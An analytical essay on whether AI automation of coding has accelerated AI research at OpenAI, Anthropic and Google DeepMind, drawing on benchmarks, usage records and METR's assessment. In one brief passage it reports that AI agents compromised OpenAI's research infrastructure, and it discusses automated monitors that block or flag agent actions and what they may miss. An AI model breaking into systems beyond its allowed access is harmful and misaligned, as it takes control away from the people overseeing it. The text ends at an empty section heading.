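If a multiplier of 2.3 applied to frontier research, it would have the same effect as 2.3 times the experiment compute. Under Greenblatt's rule for combining labour and compute, research would then be about 1.45 times as fast.

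The experts were still better at telling real improvements from noise. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point.

Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI solutions, and it found none with a major component that didn't already exist in the literature. The same was true of the experts' solutions, of which 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% changed one of the parts. Perhaps 40 hours on one chip is too little time for anyone to invent something, or the tasks don't reward invention.

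### What "verifiable" leaves out

Every TasteVal task comes with a reliable score that usually takes under ten minutes to compute. Researchers at frontier companies often have to devise their own measure of progress, which may be misleading. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made harder versions of four tasks, in which the Researcher didn't know how the scoring worked and saw no scores while working. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant. The experts didn't attempt the harder versions, so their results might have fallen just as much.

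The tasks also fit on one chip, so they don't test whether an AI can tell which results from small experiments will hold in a large training run. Frontier companies run many experiments at once, while the Researcher runs one at a time and learns from each before choosing the next.

TasteVal's biggest omission is the choice of problem, since the Researcher is given one. In early 2026, METR found no evidence that four frontier companies relied on AI agents to set their research agendas. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested a small version of choosing a problem. Six recent models read seven new papers on language models and proposed follow-up experiments in sets of five. The models predicted whether each experiment would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked the five experiments in each set by how worthwhile each was. Other AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, regardless of rank.

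AI judges considered 194 of the proposals sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would have thought of. The models often made the same proposals. For one paper, the four larger models each worked once alone and once as a team, and each time they wrote down the same check of the paper's argument first.

A model's top-ranked experiment was the most valuable of its five 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment it wrote down first was the most valuable about as often, so the ranking added little. Kanke didn't compare the models with human researchers, and AI gave all the verdicts, so the study can't show whether people would have chosen better.

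*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with a rough human reference, the work that researchers in the same area went on to do. The proposals fell well short, more because the AI didn't arrive at the same concrete approaches than because it missed the directions researchers took. This seems to conflict with TasteVal, where AI did well on concrete approaches. Feedback probably explains the difference, since the Researcher in TasteVal can drop a bad approach after one experiment, while a written proposal has to be good at the first attempt.

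Scoring an AI against what other scientists do is imperfect, though, because an AI with a better idea than theirs would lose marks for it. *TastyBench* has a similar weakness because it measures a paper's value by how quickly the paper gathers citations, which also depends on how fashionable the subject is.

Anthropic tested Claude's judgement on 129 moments from its researchers' work sessions in early 2026, each at a point where the researcher had followed a lead that turned out to be a detour. Claude saw the session up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, so the 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the staff. The rise from Opus 4.5 to Mythos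 Preview is better evidence that this kind of judgement is improving.

### Trying more ideas instead of choosing well

If AI can code any idea in minutes, a company may not need much research taste, because it could try everything. Anthropic makes the related argument that breakthroughs such as the Transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Greenblatt also thinks that a lot of current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, which very fast engineers with mediocre taste could speed up considerably.

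In *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse*, machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026) describes someone he knew who decided that all the other researchers were smarter, and built a career on becoming very good at running experiments quickly. AI agents now provide that skill at low cost. One did a day or two of experimental work for Raffel in 15 minutes, for less than a dollar. Raffel expects agents to help people explore more ideas in parallel, "assuming compute is available".

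Suppose one idea in fifty is worth adopting and a team has compute for 20 trials. On average it will find 0.4 good ideas, whether AI has written the code for 20 ideas or for 1,000. If someone can pick out a group in which one idea in ten is good, the same 20 trials will find two. Using AI to write code makes this judgement more valuable when trials are limited, because there are more ideas to choose from. But if trials take so little compute that the team can run all 1,000, it will find about 20 good ideas without any such judgement.

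*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested hundreds of ideas proposed by AI. In one task, AI proposed ways to make a small language model train faster, with 80 ideas in each of ten rounds, and saw earlier results before proposing more. The best recipe, from Claude Opus 4.5, cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, while the best human entry on a public leaderboard took 2.1 minutes.

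The search gave each idea 25 minutes of training, so 800 ideas would take up to 333 hours of machine time. GPT-5 did significantly better when it proposed 240 ideas in three rounds of 80, using the results of earlier rounds, than when it proposed 240 ideas without feedback. Even with feedback, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon stopped improving.

On the other task, training a small model to solve mathematics problems, the search reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford graduate class. Trying many ideas can therefore be enough for some problems, at least when each trial is small.

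Results from small trials can also fail to hold at larger scale. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between a weak supervisor's performance and that of a model trained on correct answers. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97% of the gap, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But their result didn't carry over cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic releases.

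When trials take a lot of compute, choosing them better saves a measurable amount of it. In *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026), an agent proposed 15 changes at every step and ran only one. When a language model chose which change to run, the agent took about 15 hours to match what it achieved in 24 hours with random choices, equivalent to having 1.6 times the compute. Its average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, or to 0.729 when the model could run small pilot experiments before choosing.

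If the agent could run all 15 changes at each step and keep the best, without the extra runs counting against its time, it would score 0.748. Using pilots to choose therefore captured about 70% of the possible gain from this kind of selection. Most further improvement would have to come from proposing better changes.

Spending more on thinking may also save compute. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5 keep reasoning between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It then used the chip about 1.38 times as efficiently, and the total cost rose 53%, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 means there may have been no gain in efficiency.

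Faster experiments could also improve taste. According to *Research is exploration*, people build taste from the results of experiments, and it goes out of date as a field moves on. If that also holds for AI, a company that uses faster coding to run more small experiments will gradually get better at choosing the large ones, provided the lessons still apply at the larger scale.

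## Records of daily work inside AI companies

Tests like TasteVal measure AI on small, already defined problems. Epoch AI points out that full automation of AI research has been very hard to measure, so people have relied on proxies, such as growth in computing power or the length of tasks that AI can complete. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published more direct evidence from records of how their staff use AI agents.

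### Three agent-workdays for each human one

OpenAI found that before June, coding agents in its research organisation ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as more than three days of research output for every human day, but OpenAI measured the agents' running time, not their output. Eight hours of running time counts as a full workday whether the agent spends it chasing the wrong bug or finishing a month's work.

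Use was also uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts almost everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. A minority of heavy users may well account for most of the running time.

Growth in use is no better a measure of progress. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use in the company's research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. Median use in the legal department was 13 times higher, but the amount of legal work done there presumably didn't grow 13-fold.

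The number of experiments is a more relevant measure. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI rose through 2026 and in August reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. Use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew over the same period, but the company's compute also grew significantly. If compute per researcher grew as fast as experiments per researcher, faster coding might have contributed nothing. The count also treats a ten-minute test the same as a week-long training run. Researchers had predicted in interviews that automated coding would first increase the number of small experiments, and the record count is consistent with that prediction but doesn't confirm it.

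### Fewer questions for the support teams

Demand for human technical help has fallen, which is better evidence that agents remove a real delay. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments ran into trouble. Attendance declined in 2026, and one team has stopped holding the sessions so it can work on other improvements. Researchers also post fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions have gone.

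A researcher whose experiment breaks no longer has to wait for someone on another team to look at it, which shortens experiment turnaround and frees the specialist's time. But the number of questions doesn't measure how long people used to wait for answers, so nobody can calculate from it how much faster experiments now finish.

OpenAI also used Epoch's list of research tasks to classify the tokens its agents generated. In January, most went into code for research and infrastructure. By August, all categories had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the tokens.

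Token counts are a poor measure of planning, because deciding which project to drop may take one paragraph, while the code for that project may take thousands of lines. An agent could therefore influence many decisions while writing little about them. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

### Success without help

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. It grouped the tasks by how long they would probably take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. However, someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

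For its November update, OpenAI estimated how often agents finished a task without intervention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the results for two lengths of task.

| Time a person would need | Unaided success, March 2026 | Unaided success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of the remaining tasks presumably succeeded after a person stepped in, so the agents were useful more often than the table shows.

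Doubling an agent's success rate can also much more than double the time it saves. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If failed attempts are useless, a success rate of 23% saves the researcher only 0.23 × 3 − 0.5 = 0.19 hours per task on average. At 46%, the saving is 0.88 hours, more than four times as much.

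Checking can take far longer than half an hour. On 6 October OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others. A researcher who builds on an agent's result before finding such an error can lose more time than the agent saved.

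It's also unclear how much of the rise in success comes from better agents. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of tasks changed between March and October. Suppose agents succeed at 70% of routine tasks and 10% of unusual ones, and never improve. If researchers learn what agents are good at, and routine tasks go from 22% to 60% of what they delegate, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46%.

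The bias could equally go the other way. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks than before. If the tasks within each length group also became harder, the figures understate the agents' improvement. Most of the increase is probably real, since models got much better in 2026 by many other measures. But a 46% success rate on the tasks researchers chose to delegate doesn't mean agents could do 46% of all research tasks of that length.

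### Uneven progress within engineering

In September, OpenAI staff reported that the company's agents were especially good at fixing problems with research infrastructure. In November, OpenAI said the agents' performance was still uneven.

Most of the researchers interviewed in 2024 and 2025 expected AI to automate coding first and other parts of research later. But the order may not be that simple, because some engineering jobs may be much harder to automate than others. Anthropic counts writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training as engineering, as distinct from research.

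One likely reason is that some jobs are easier to specify and check than others. Someone who monitors a run watches for known signs of trouble, such as a crash or a jump in the error rate, and usually knows what a healthy run looks like. Code that runs a finished model for customers has to work with a large existing system and use the chips efficiently, and a mistake can affect every user. An agent could therefore be reliable at monitoring, which needs little code, and still struggle with some programming.

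This matters for interpreting figures such as Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per person. AI could write most of a company's code and still often fail at the code that delays a particular project. Kwa allowed for a similar possibility by giving high-stakes code a much smaller speed-up than low-stakes code. Coding could therefore remain a bottleneck on some projects after AI has taken over most of it.

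Monitoring also saves compute. If a run fails at midnight and nobody checks it until morning, it can waste eight hours of chip time. An agent could save most of that time by restarting the run within minutes.

### What OpenAI's researchers would trade for their agents

By October the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, about four times as much as in mid-August. Each researcher's agents ran for a combined average of 5.7 workdays per day. More than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day. At $2,400 a day, a year of 250 working days would come to $600,000. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but the chips that run the agents could have run experiments instead.

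OpenAI surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. For a team of ten, this means that six people with agents would be as valuable as ten without, which is equivalent to multiplying the staff by 10/6, or about 1.67.

That is well below the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's staff reported in March. Adding researchers increases output less than speeding up the existing ones by the same factor, so the implied speedup per researcher is lower still. Under Greenblatt's rule for combining labour and compute, even 1.67 times the labour would make research only about 1.3 times as fast.

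The question has an advantage over asking people how much more they get done, because it makes them compare agents with something else of value. Respondents didn't have to make the trade, though, and may have been reluctant to say that their team could do without half of their colleagues. They may also have assumed that the least productive colleagues would leave first, in which case losing 40% of the people would reduce the work done by less than 40%.

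In interviews for the same report, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", or large amounts of poor-quality output. OpenAI had taken a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers credited these to people. They said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the main phase of training, for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

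If those accounts are right, then between one version of a model and the next, AI began to contribute to the most important ideas. The evidence is weak, because "helped" could mean anything from proposing an idea to running the analysis that led a person to it. Some of Anthropic's employees had overestimated similar contributions from Mythos Preview.

OpenAI's November report has three measures of output: lines of code changed, research experiments, and a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Only the index measures whether the models got better. A company could double the lines of code it changes and the experiments it runs without releasing its next model any sooner.

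### When OpenAI restricted its best model

Two security problems in the summer of 2026 disrupted OpenAI's use of compute for reinforcement learning. On 20 July, after the discovery that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, which runs programs in isolation from one another. It restored the service with significant restrictions, and compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their workflows. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Most of the compute that Astra-class models still used for reinforcement learning in that period went to testing safety and security improvements.

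The company had as many chips during those weeks as before, and presumably as many ideas. The bottlenecks for the affected experiments were the engineering needed to run them in the new environment and OpenAI's confidence that it could run them safely. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. Faster coding could help with the engineering, but part of Pachocki's point is that people can't trust agents just because they work quickly.

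On 7 August, early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities led OpenAI to confine the model to more secure research environments. The following week, chip allocation to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

Together, these percentages imply that before the new restriction, about 255 of every 1,000 chips in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed were running Astra-class models and 745 were running others. Astra-class models then lost about 151 chips and the others gained about 128, so the total fell by about 23, or roughly 2%.

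So within a week, researchers had found other uses for most of the chips that Astra could no longer use. If they had needed months to think of experiments or write the code, many chips would have stood idle. This fits the backlog that one of Forethought's interviewees described in 2024. It also counts against the idea that coding was holding back work at OpenAI so much that extra chips would have been useless.

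But the episode doesn't show that compute was the bottleneck. OpenAI already had the chips and had to pay for them whether it used them or not, so almost any experiment was better than none. Researchers may have switched an experiment from Astra to an older model with a few changes to the settings, and learned much less from it. OpenAI describes the pattern as consistent with substitution, but it reports only how researchers used the chips and doesn't say what they learned.

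The restriction freed people as well as chips, since someone who had planned to spend the week on Astra experiments now had time to prepare others. OpenAI had the same number of researchers and chips as the week before, so the episode can't show whether another researcher or another thousand chips would have added more. Answering that would take an experiment like the one Cunningham and colleagues proposed.

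### How much of the work Claude leads

Anthropic published its own measure in September 2026, in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company rated how far Claude had automated each kind of AI research and development task, and plotted the share of work at each level over time. It used Epoch's scale of six levels, from AL0 to AL5. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology news outlet, describes the main steps:

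- At the bottom of the scale, AI plays no part in the work.
- At the next steps up, AI first assists a person and then collaborates with one.
- At AL4, AI leads. It does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person only supervises.
- At AL5, AI does the work entirely by itself.

In February 2026, Claude led less than 1% of the work that Anthropic measured. By August it led about 26%, and more than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above. So in at least 64% of the work, Claude collaborated but a person still did a substantial part. None of the work had reached AL5.

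The Rundown AI describes an example in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The decision may take the engineer only minutes, but deployment has to wait for it.

To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It grouped them into 542 categories of varying breadth, 378 of them in the narrowest tier. Claude then investigated how people carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. The index covers far more of the job than OpenAI's success rates do, because it includes work that nobody delegated to an agent.

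The underlying change may have been less abrupt than the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. If Claude was doing almost half of many tasks in February and slightly more than half in August, a modest improvement could have moved all of those tasks into the "leads" level. Conversely, Claude could become much more useful within a level without changing the graph.

Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, so the 26% can give a rough idea of the labour involved. If that part of the work took people no time and they did everything else at the old speed, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35. The work on which Claude collaborates could add much more, but we can't work out how many hours it saves just from knowing that it collaborates. The weighting could also understate the gain if it reflects the time people spend on each task now, because a task would then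 count for less as AI takes it over.

A company can supervise its AI agents without having a person read everything they do. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its agents made in August. One monitoring system checks actions before the agents carry them out, and it blocked about one in 47,000. Another reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a person. Anthropic has therefore avoided much of the delay that human review would cause, but only by trusting automatic monitors with nearly all of the reviewing.

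### The companies as their own judges

Both companies used AI to grade the work of AI. A copy of Claude without evidence of how a task went may accept another copy's confident account of it, and a separate grader with the same training is likely to miss some of the same errors. OpenAI's classifier at least looked for tasks with a known outcome, which makes its judgments more reliable but probably also favours work that is easy to check.

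The companies have commercial reasons to publish large numbers, too. OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, an essay on what businesses can gain from AI, repeats the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays as an example from the company's own staff. Anthropic's motives are more mixed, because its chief executive has called for companies to slow down together, and rapid automation is part of the argument for doing so. These motives don't make the figures wrong, and OpenAI volunteered several facts that make its own less impressive, including the growth in compute and the frequent interventions.

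Outsiders could check such claims if they had access to the records. Anthropic plans to embed independent evaluators and let them monitor measures like its automation index. An early outside check, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how difficult this will be. The evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who had seen it, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

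Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Its main competitors already have many chips and coding agents. If reading a few pages could still make them faster, knowledge of which ideas work is scarce enough to be worth protecting.

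## Whether AI progress itself has sped up

If compute or research taste already limits AI research, automated coding should let companies write more code and run more small experiments without making their models improve much faster. By October 2026, AI was writing most of the code at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which made it possible to start testing that prediction.

A faster pace wouldn't refute the prediction by itself, because progress can speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration to April 2024, when the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise 90% faster. The length of tasks AI can complete, as METR measures it, began to grow 40% faster that October. Epoch links both changes to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and to heavier use of reinforcement learning.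 Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to past scores and checked how well each predicted scores left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures.

In April 2024, coding agents did not yet write most of the code at any leading company, so a new way of training models can nearly double the pace of AI progress without them. To test whether AI coding speeds up progress, researchers therefore need to find a change in pace after AI began writing most of the code, and a reason to attribute that change to AI.

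### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR looked for both at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also showed the team its forecasts for a future model. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that the team worked from records and interviews and never asked to try the unreleased models. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though Anthropic supplied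 free tokens for the work.

The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny gives these estimates:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
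| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made roughly two years' worth of progress in the year to October 2026.

Mowshowitz reports that the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration and Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times the old pace for the year. This makes METR's result a little more credible, since people are less likely to talk themselves into a result they didn't expect.

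### A lasting change or a single jump

The size of the acceleration depends on its assumed starting date. Anthropic tried two when it released Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, AECI growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it changed with Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. The larger increase came almost entirely from a jump of about eight points in the two months before Mythos Preview.

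A jump like that could be a one-time event. If Mythos Preview scored higher mainly because it was a much bigger model, later models might improve from the new level at the old pace. Mowshowitz grants that someone who looks only at released models can still explain the jump this way.

METR could also look at Anthropic's unreleased models. It dated each one by when most employees got access, which Brinsa considers one of the most useful facts in the assessment. Including the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and a single jump no longer fits the scores. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

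A bigger problem is that the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. METR suggests two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, so that part of the later rise only corrects them. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison misleading. A third possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. A company that adopts methods its competitors have already found can improve faster than the field for a while, with or without AI.

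The reasoning models of 2024 are a less likely explanation. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, about when the earlier acceleration that Epoch found began, so its pace already includes most of that gain. But the period is short, and METR notes that it could be overestimating the change if, among other things, progress was unusually slow then.

### Why METR credits AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. If the pace is now 1.3 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to 1.24 times, and if it has tripled, to 2.6 times. METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

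Outsiders can't easily judge the 80% figure. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but could not publish key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would help distinguish the effects of better research from those of bigger training runs, and the details of bottlenecks would help show which input was in short supply.

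METR saw no clear bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This is its most relevant conclusion, but METR does not present the evidence for it.

Halfway through the process, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than usual, though none of this shows that the estimate is wrong.

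Anthropic's private estimate was close to METR's. The company said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate of a speedup just under 2x and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2x. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97x. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because METR and Anthropic used much the same data.

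METR also found that AI could not yet, entirely by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". If METR is right about the pace and its cause, progress became nearly twice as fast while people still had to guide the most important work. That would be surprising if a shortage of good ideas had been the only thing holding research back, so making it easier to carry out existing ideas must have helped.

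One researcher told METR in an interview that they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code", as quoted in Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written article. This implies that further gains in coding would now help this researcher less than earlier gains did.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra works backwards from a doubled pace to the researcher uplift it would require. Training compute and better algorithms multiply each other, and training compute has not grown faster than before. The algorithms therefore have to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Redwood Research's split, with two thirds of progress from algorithms and one third from training compute, gives the lower figure:

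(2/3 × 2.5) + (1/3 × 1) = 2

Cotra then uses a range of 2 to 3 for the speed-up in algorithmic progress, to allow for doubt about its size and how much of it is due to AI. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and experiment compute is no larger than it would have been anyway, the uplift needed to produce that speed-up is its square, or 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for October is 10, and Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

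These numbers are far higher than most other estimates of researcher uplift. Kwa's models of Anthropic's code in the second quarter of 2026 gave a plausible range of 1.5 to 3 times, and in October OpenAI's staff valued their agents about as much as having a team two thirds larger. AI models improved considerably between spring and autumn, which could explain part of the gap. The staff may also be overestimating, as the open-source developers did in METR's first trial, or overall progress may have less than doubled.

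If the figure of 12 is right and AI has raised the overall pace to 1.8 times, algorithms are improving about 2.2 times as fast, and the exponent on labour is only log 2.2 / log 12 ≈ 0.32. That is near the bottom of the range Redwood considers plausible, and would mean that a large increase in researchers' speed produces only a fairly modest gain in progress.

Experiment compute may also have grown faster than usual, in which case researchers would not have to be nearly as fast to close the gap.

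### Experiment compute's share of the credit

METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that Anthropic could have kept training compute on its usual path and still given its researchers many more chips for experiments. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to do so, because fast researchers without chips can't find out which of their ideas work.

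The calculation starts from Greenblatt's rule, in which the speed of research is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Suppose AI makes Anthropic's staff *K* times as productive. They now have more ideas ready to test, so each chip is more useful than before. If extra chips cost the same as earlier ones and research is as valuable as before, the company does best to increase experiment compute until that has also grown *K*-fold. Research then goes

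*K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*

times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, 55% of the gain comes directly from AI and 45% from the extra compute. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR credits to AI. Barlark gives the result as 44% for AI and 36% for compute, and the other 20% stays unexplained.

This would bring the estimates of researcher uplift closer together. If Anthropic's experiment compute grew 2.5-fold beyond its old trend, an uplift of 2.5, which is within Kwa's range, would be enough to make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast and double the overall pace. Without the extra compute, the same uplift would make algorithms improve only 2.5^0.55 ≈ 1.66 times as fast and raise the overall pace by a factor of about 1.4.

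The interviews are also consistent with this explanation. One researcher told METR that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works, and another described trying many more experiments at once. Researchers who work this way will use more chips if they can get them.

The weak point is the price of the chips. Anthropic has to buy them or take them from training runs and paying customers, so each further doubling of experiment compute probably costs more than the last. Tadepalli acknowledges this, and calculates that AI's share reaches 80% only if the marginal cost rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling. It takes much less than that to undo the claim that AI's share is below half, though. In the same model, if each doubling of compute multiplies the marginal cost by 2^γ, AI's part of the joint gain is

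(0.55 + γ) / (1 + γ)

| Rise in marginal cost with each doubling of compute | AI's part of the joint gain | AI's part of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% |
| 1.15× | 63% | 50% |
| 1.5× | 72% | 57% |
| 2× | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5× | 81% | 64% |

The last column multiplies AI's share of the joint gain by METR's 80%. With a rise of only 15% per doubling, AI's share returns to half. Because chips are scarce and Anthropic's customers want them too, a share somewhat above half seems at least as likely as 44%.

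Tadepalli also answers other objections. If labour and compute are complements, AI's share of the gain stays below 75% even when the marginal cost quadruples with each doubling. Anthropic may have been slow to move its chips, but AI's share would reach 80% for that reason only if the company had made less than a third of the optimal reallocation after a year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if the leading companies paid so little attention to how they divide their compute. METR's figure would also be about right if labour counted for nine times as much as compute in research. That is hard to believe if companies spend roughly in line with what each contributes, because they spend less on research staff than on research compute.

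This argument is about what Anthropic should have done, and there is no public data on whether its experiment compute grew that fast. The company did have more money to spend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that its revenue grew about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI. Yearly figures for experiment compute would settle much of the dispute, and the division of compute is one of the three measures that Anthropic proposed in September for tracking AI development.

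METR and Tadepalli may also disagree less than their percentages suggest. If Anthropic added chips only because AI had made its researchers so productive, then AI caused the full 80%, since neither the faster work nor the extra chips would have appeared without it. But if experiment compute had been limited, the same AI would have produced a much smaller acceleration. The smaller share is more useful for judging what coding can do by itself, and it is also why Tadepalli favours regulating research compute.

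METR did not foresee a significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. Tadepalli takes this to mean that Anthropic can keep adding chips, not that research no longer needs them.

### Google DeepMind's steady line

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's own AI research and development. It also found that AI was automating some components of the work while people remained involved.

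According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon, the first Gemini 4 model, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and more organisational investment.

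This is close to the prediction at the start. AI came to write most of the code, but the pace of progress stayed about the same. When a model beat the trend, the company credited compute and organisation.

DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded less sceptical a few weeks later. He told the *Financial Times*, in an interview published on 29 November, that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and their fast release schedule, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal uses the term for AI that helps researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and debug. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people.

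The two statements could both be true. AI could contribute a lot to a model without speeding up progress, if progress would otherwise have slowed as improvements got harder to find. Kavukcuoglu was also talking about the whole Gemini 4 series, most of which came out after Argon. But the October report is better evidence about the pace of progress, because it compared scores over time and the interview included no comparable figure.

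The release schedule adds little evidence that AI progress has sped up. Faisal counts four Gemini 4 models released between 13 October and 18 November, each with a different balance of speed and depth, but a company can produce several such versions from much the same research.

### Why the two companies might differ

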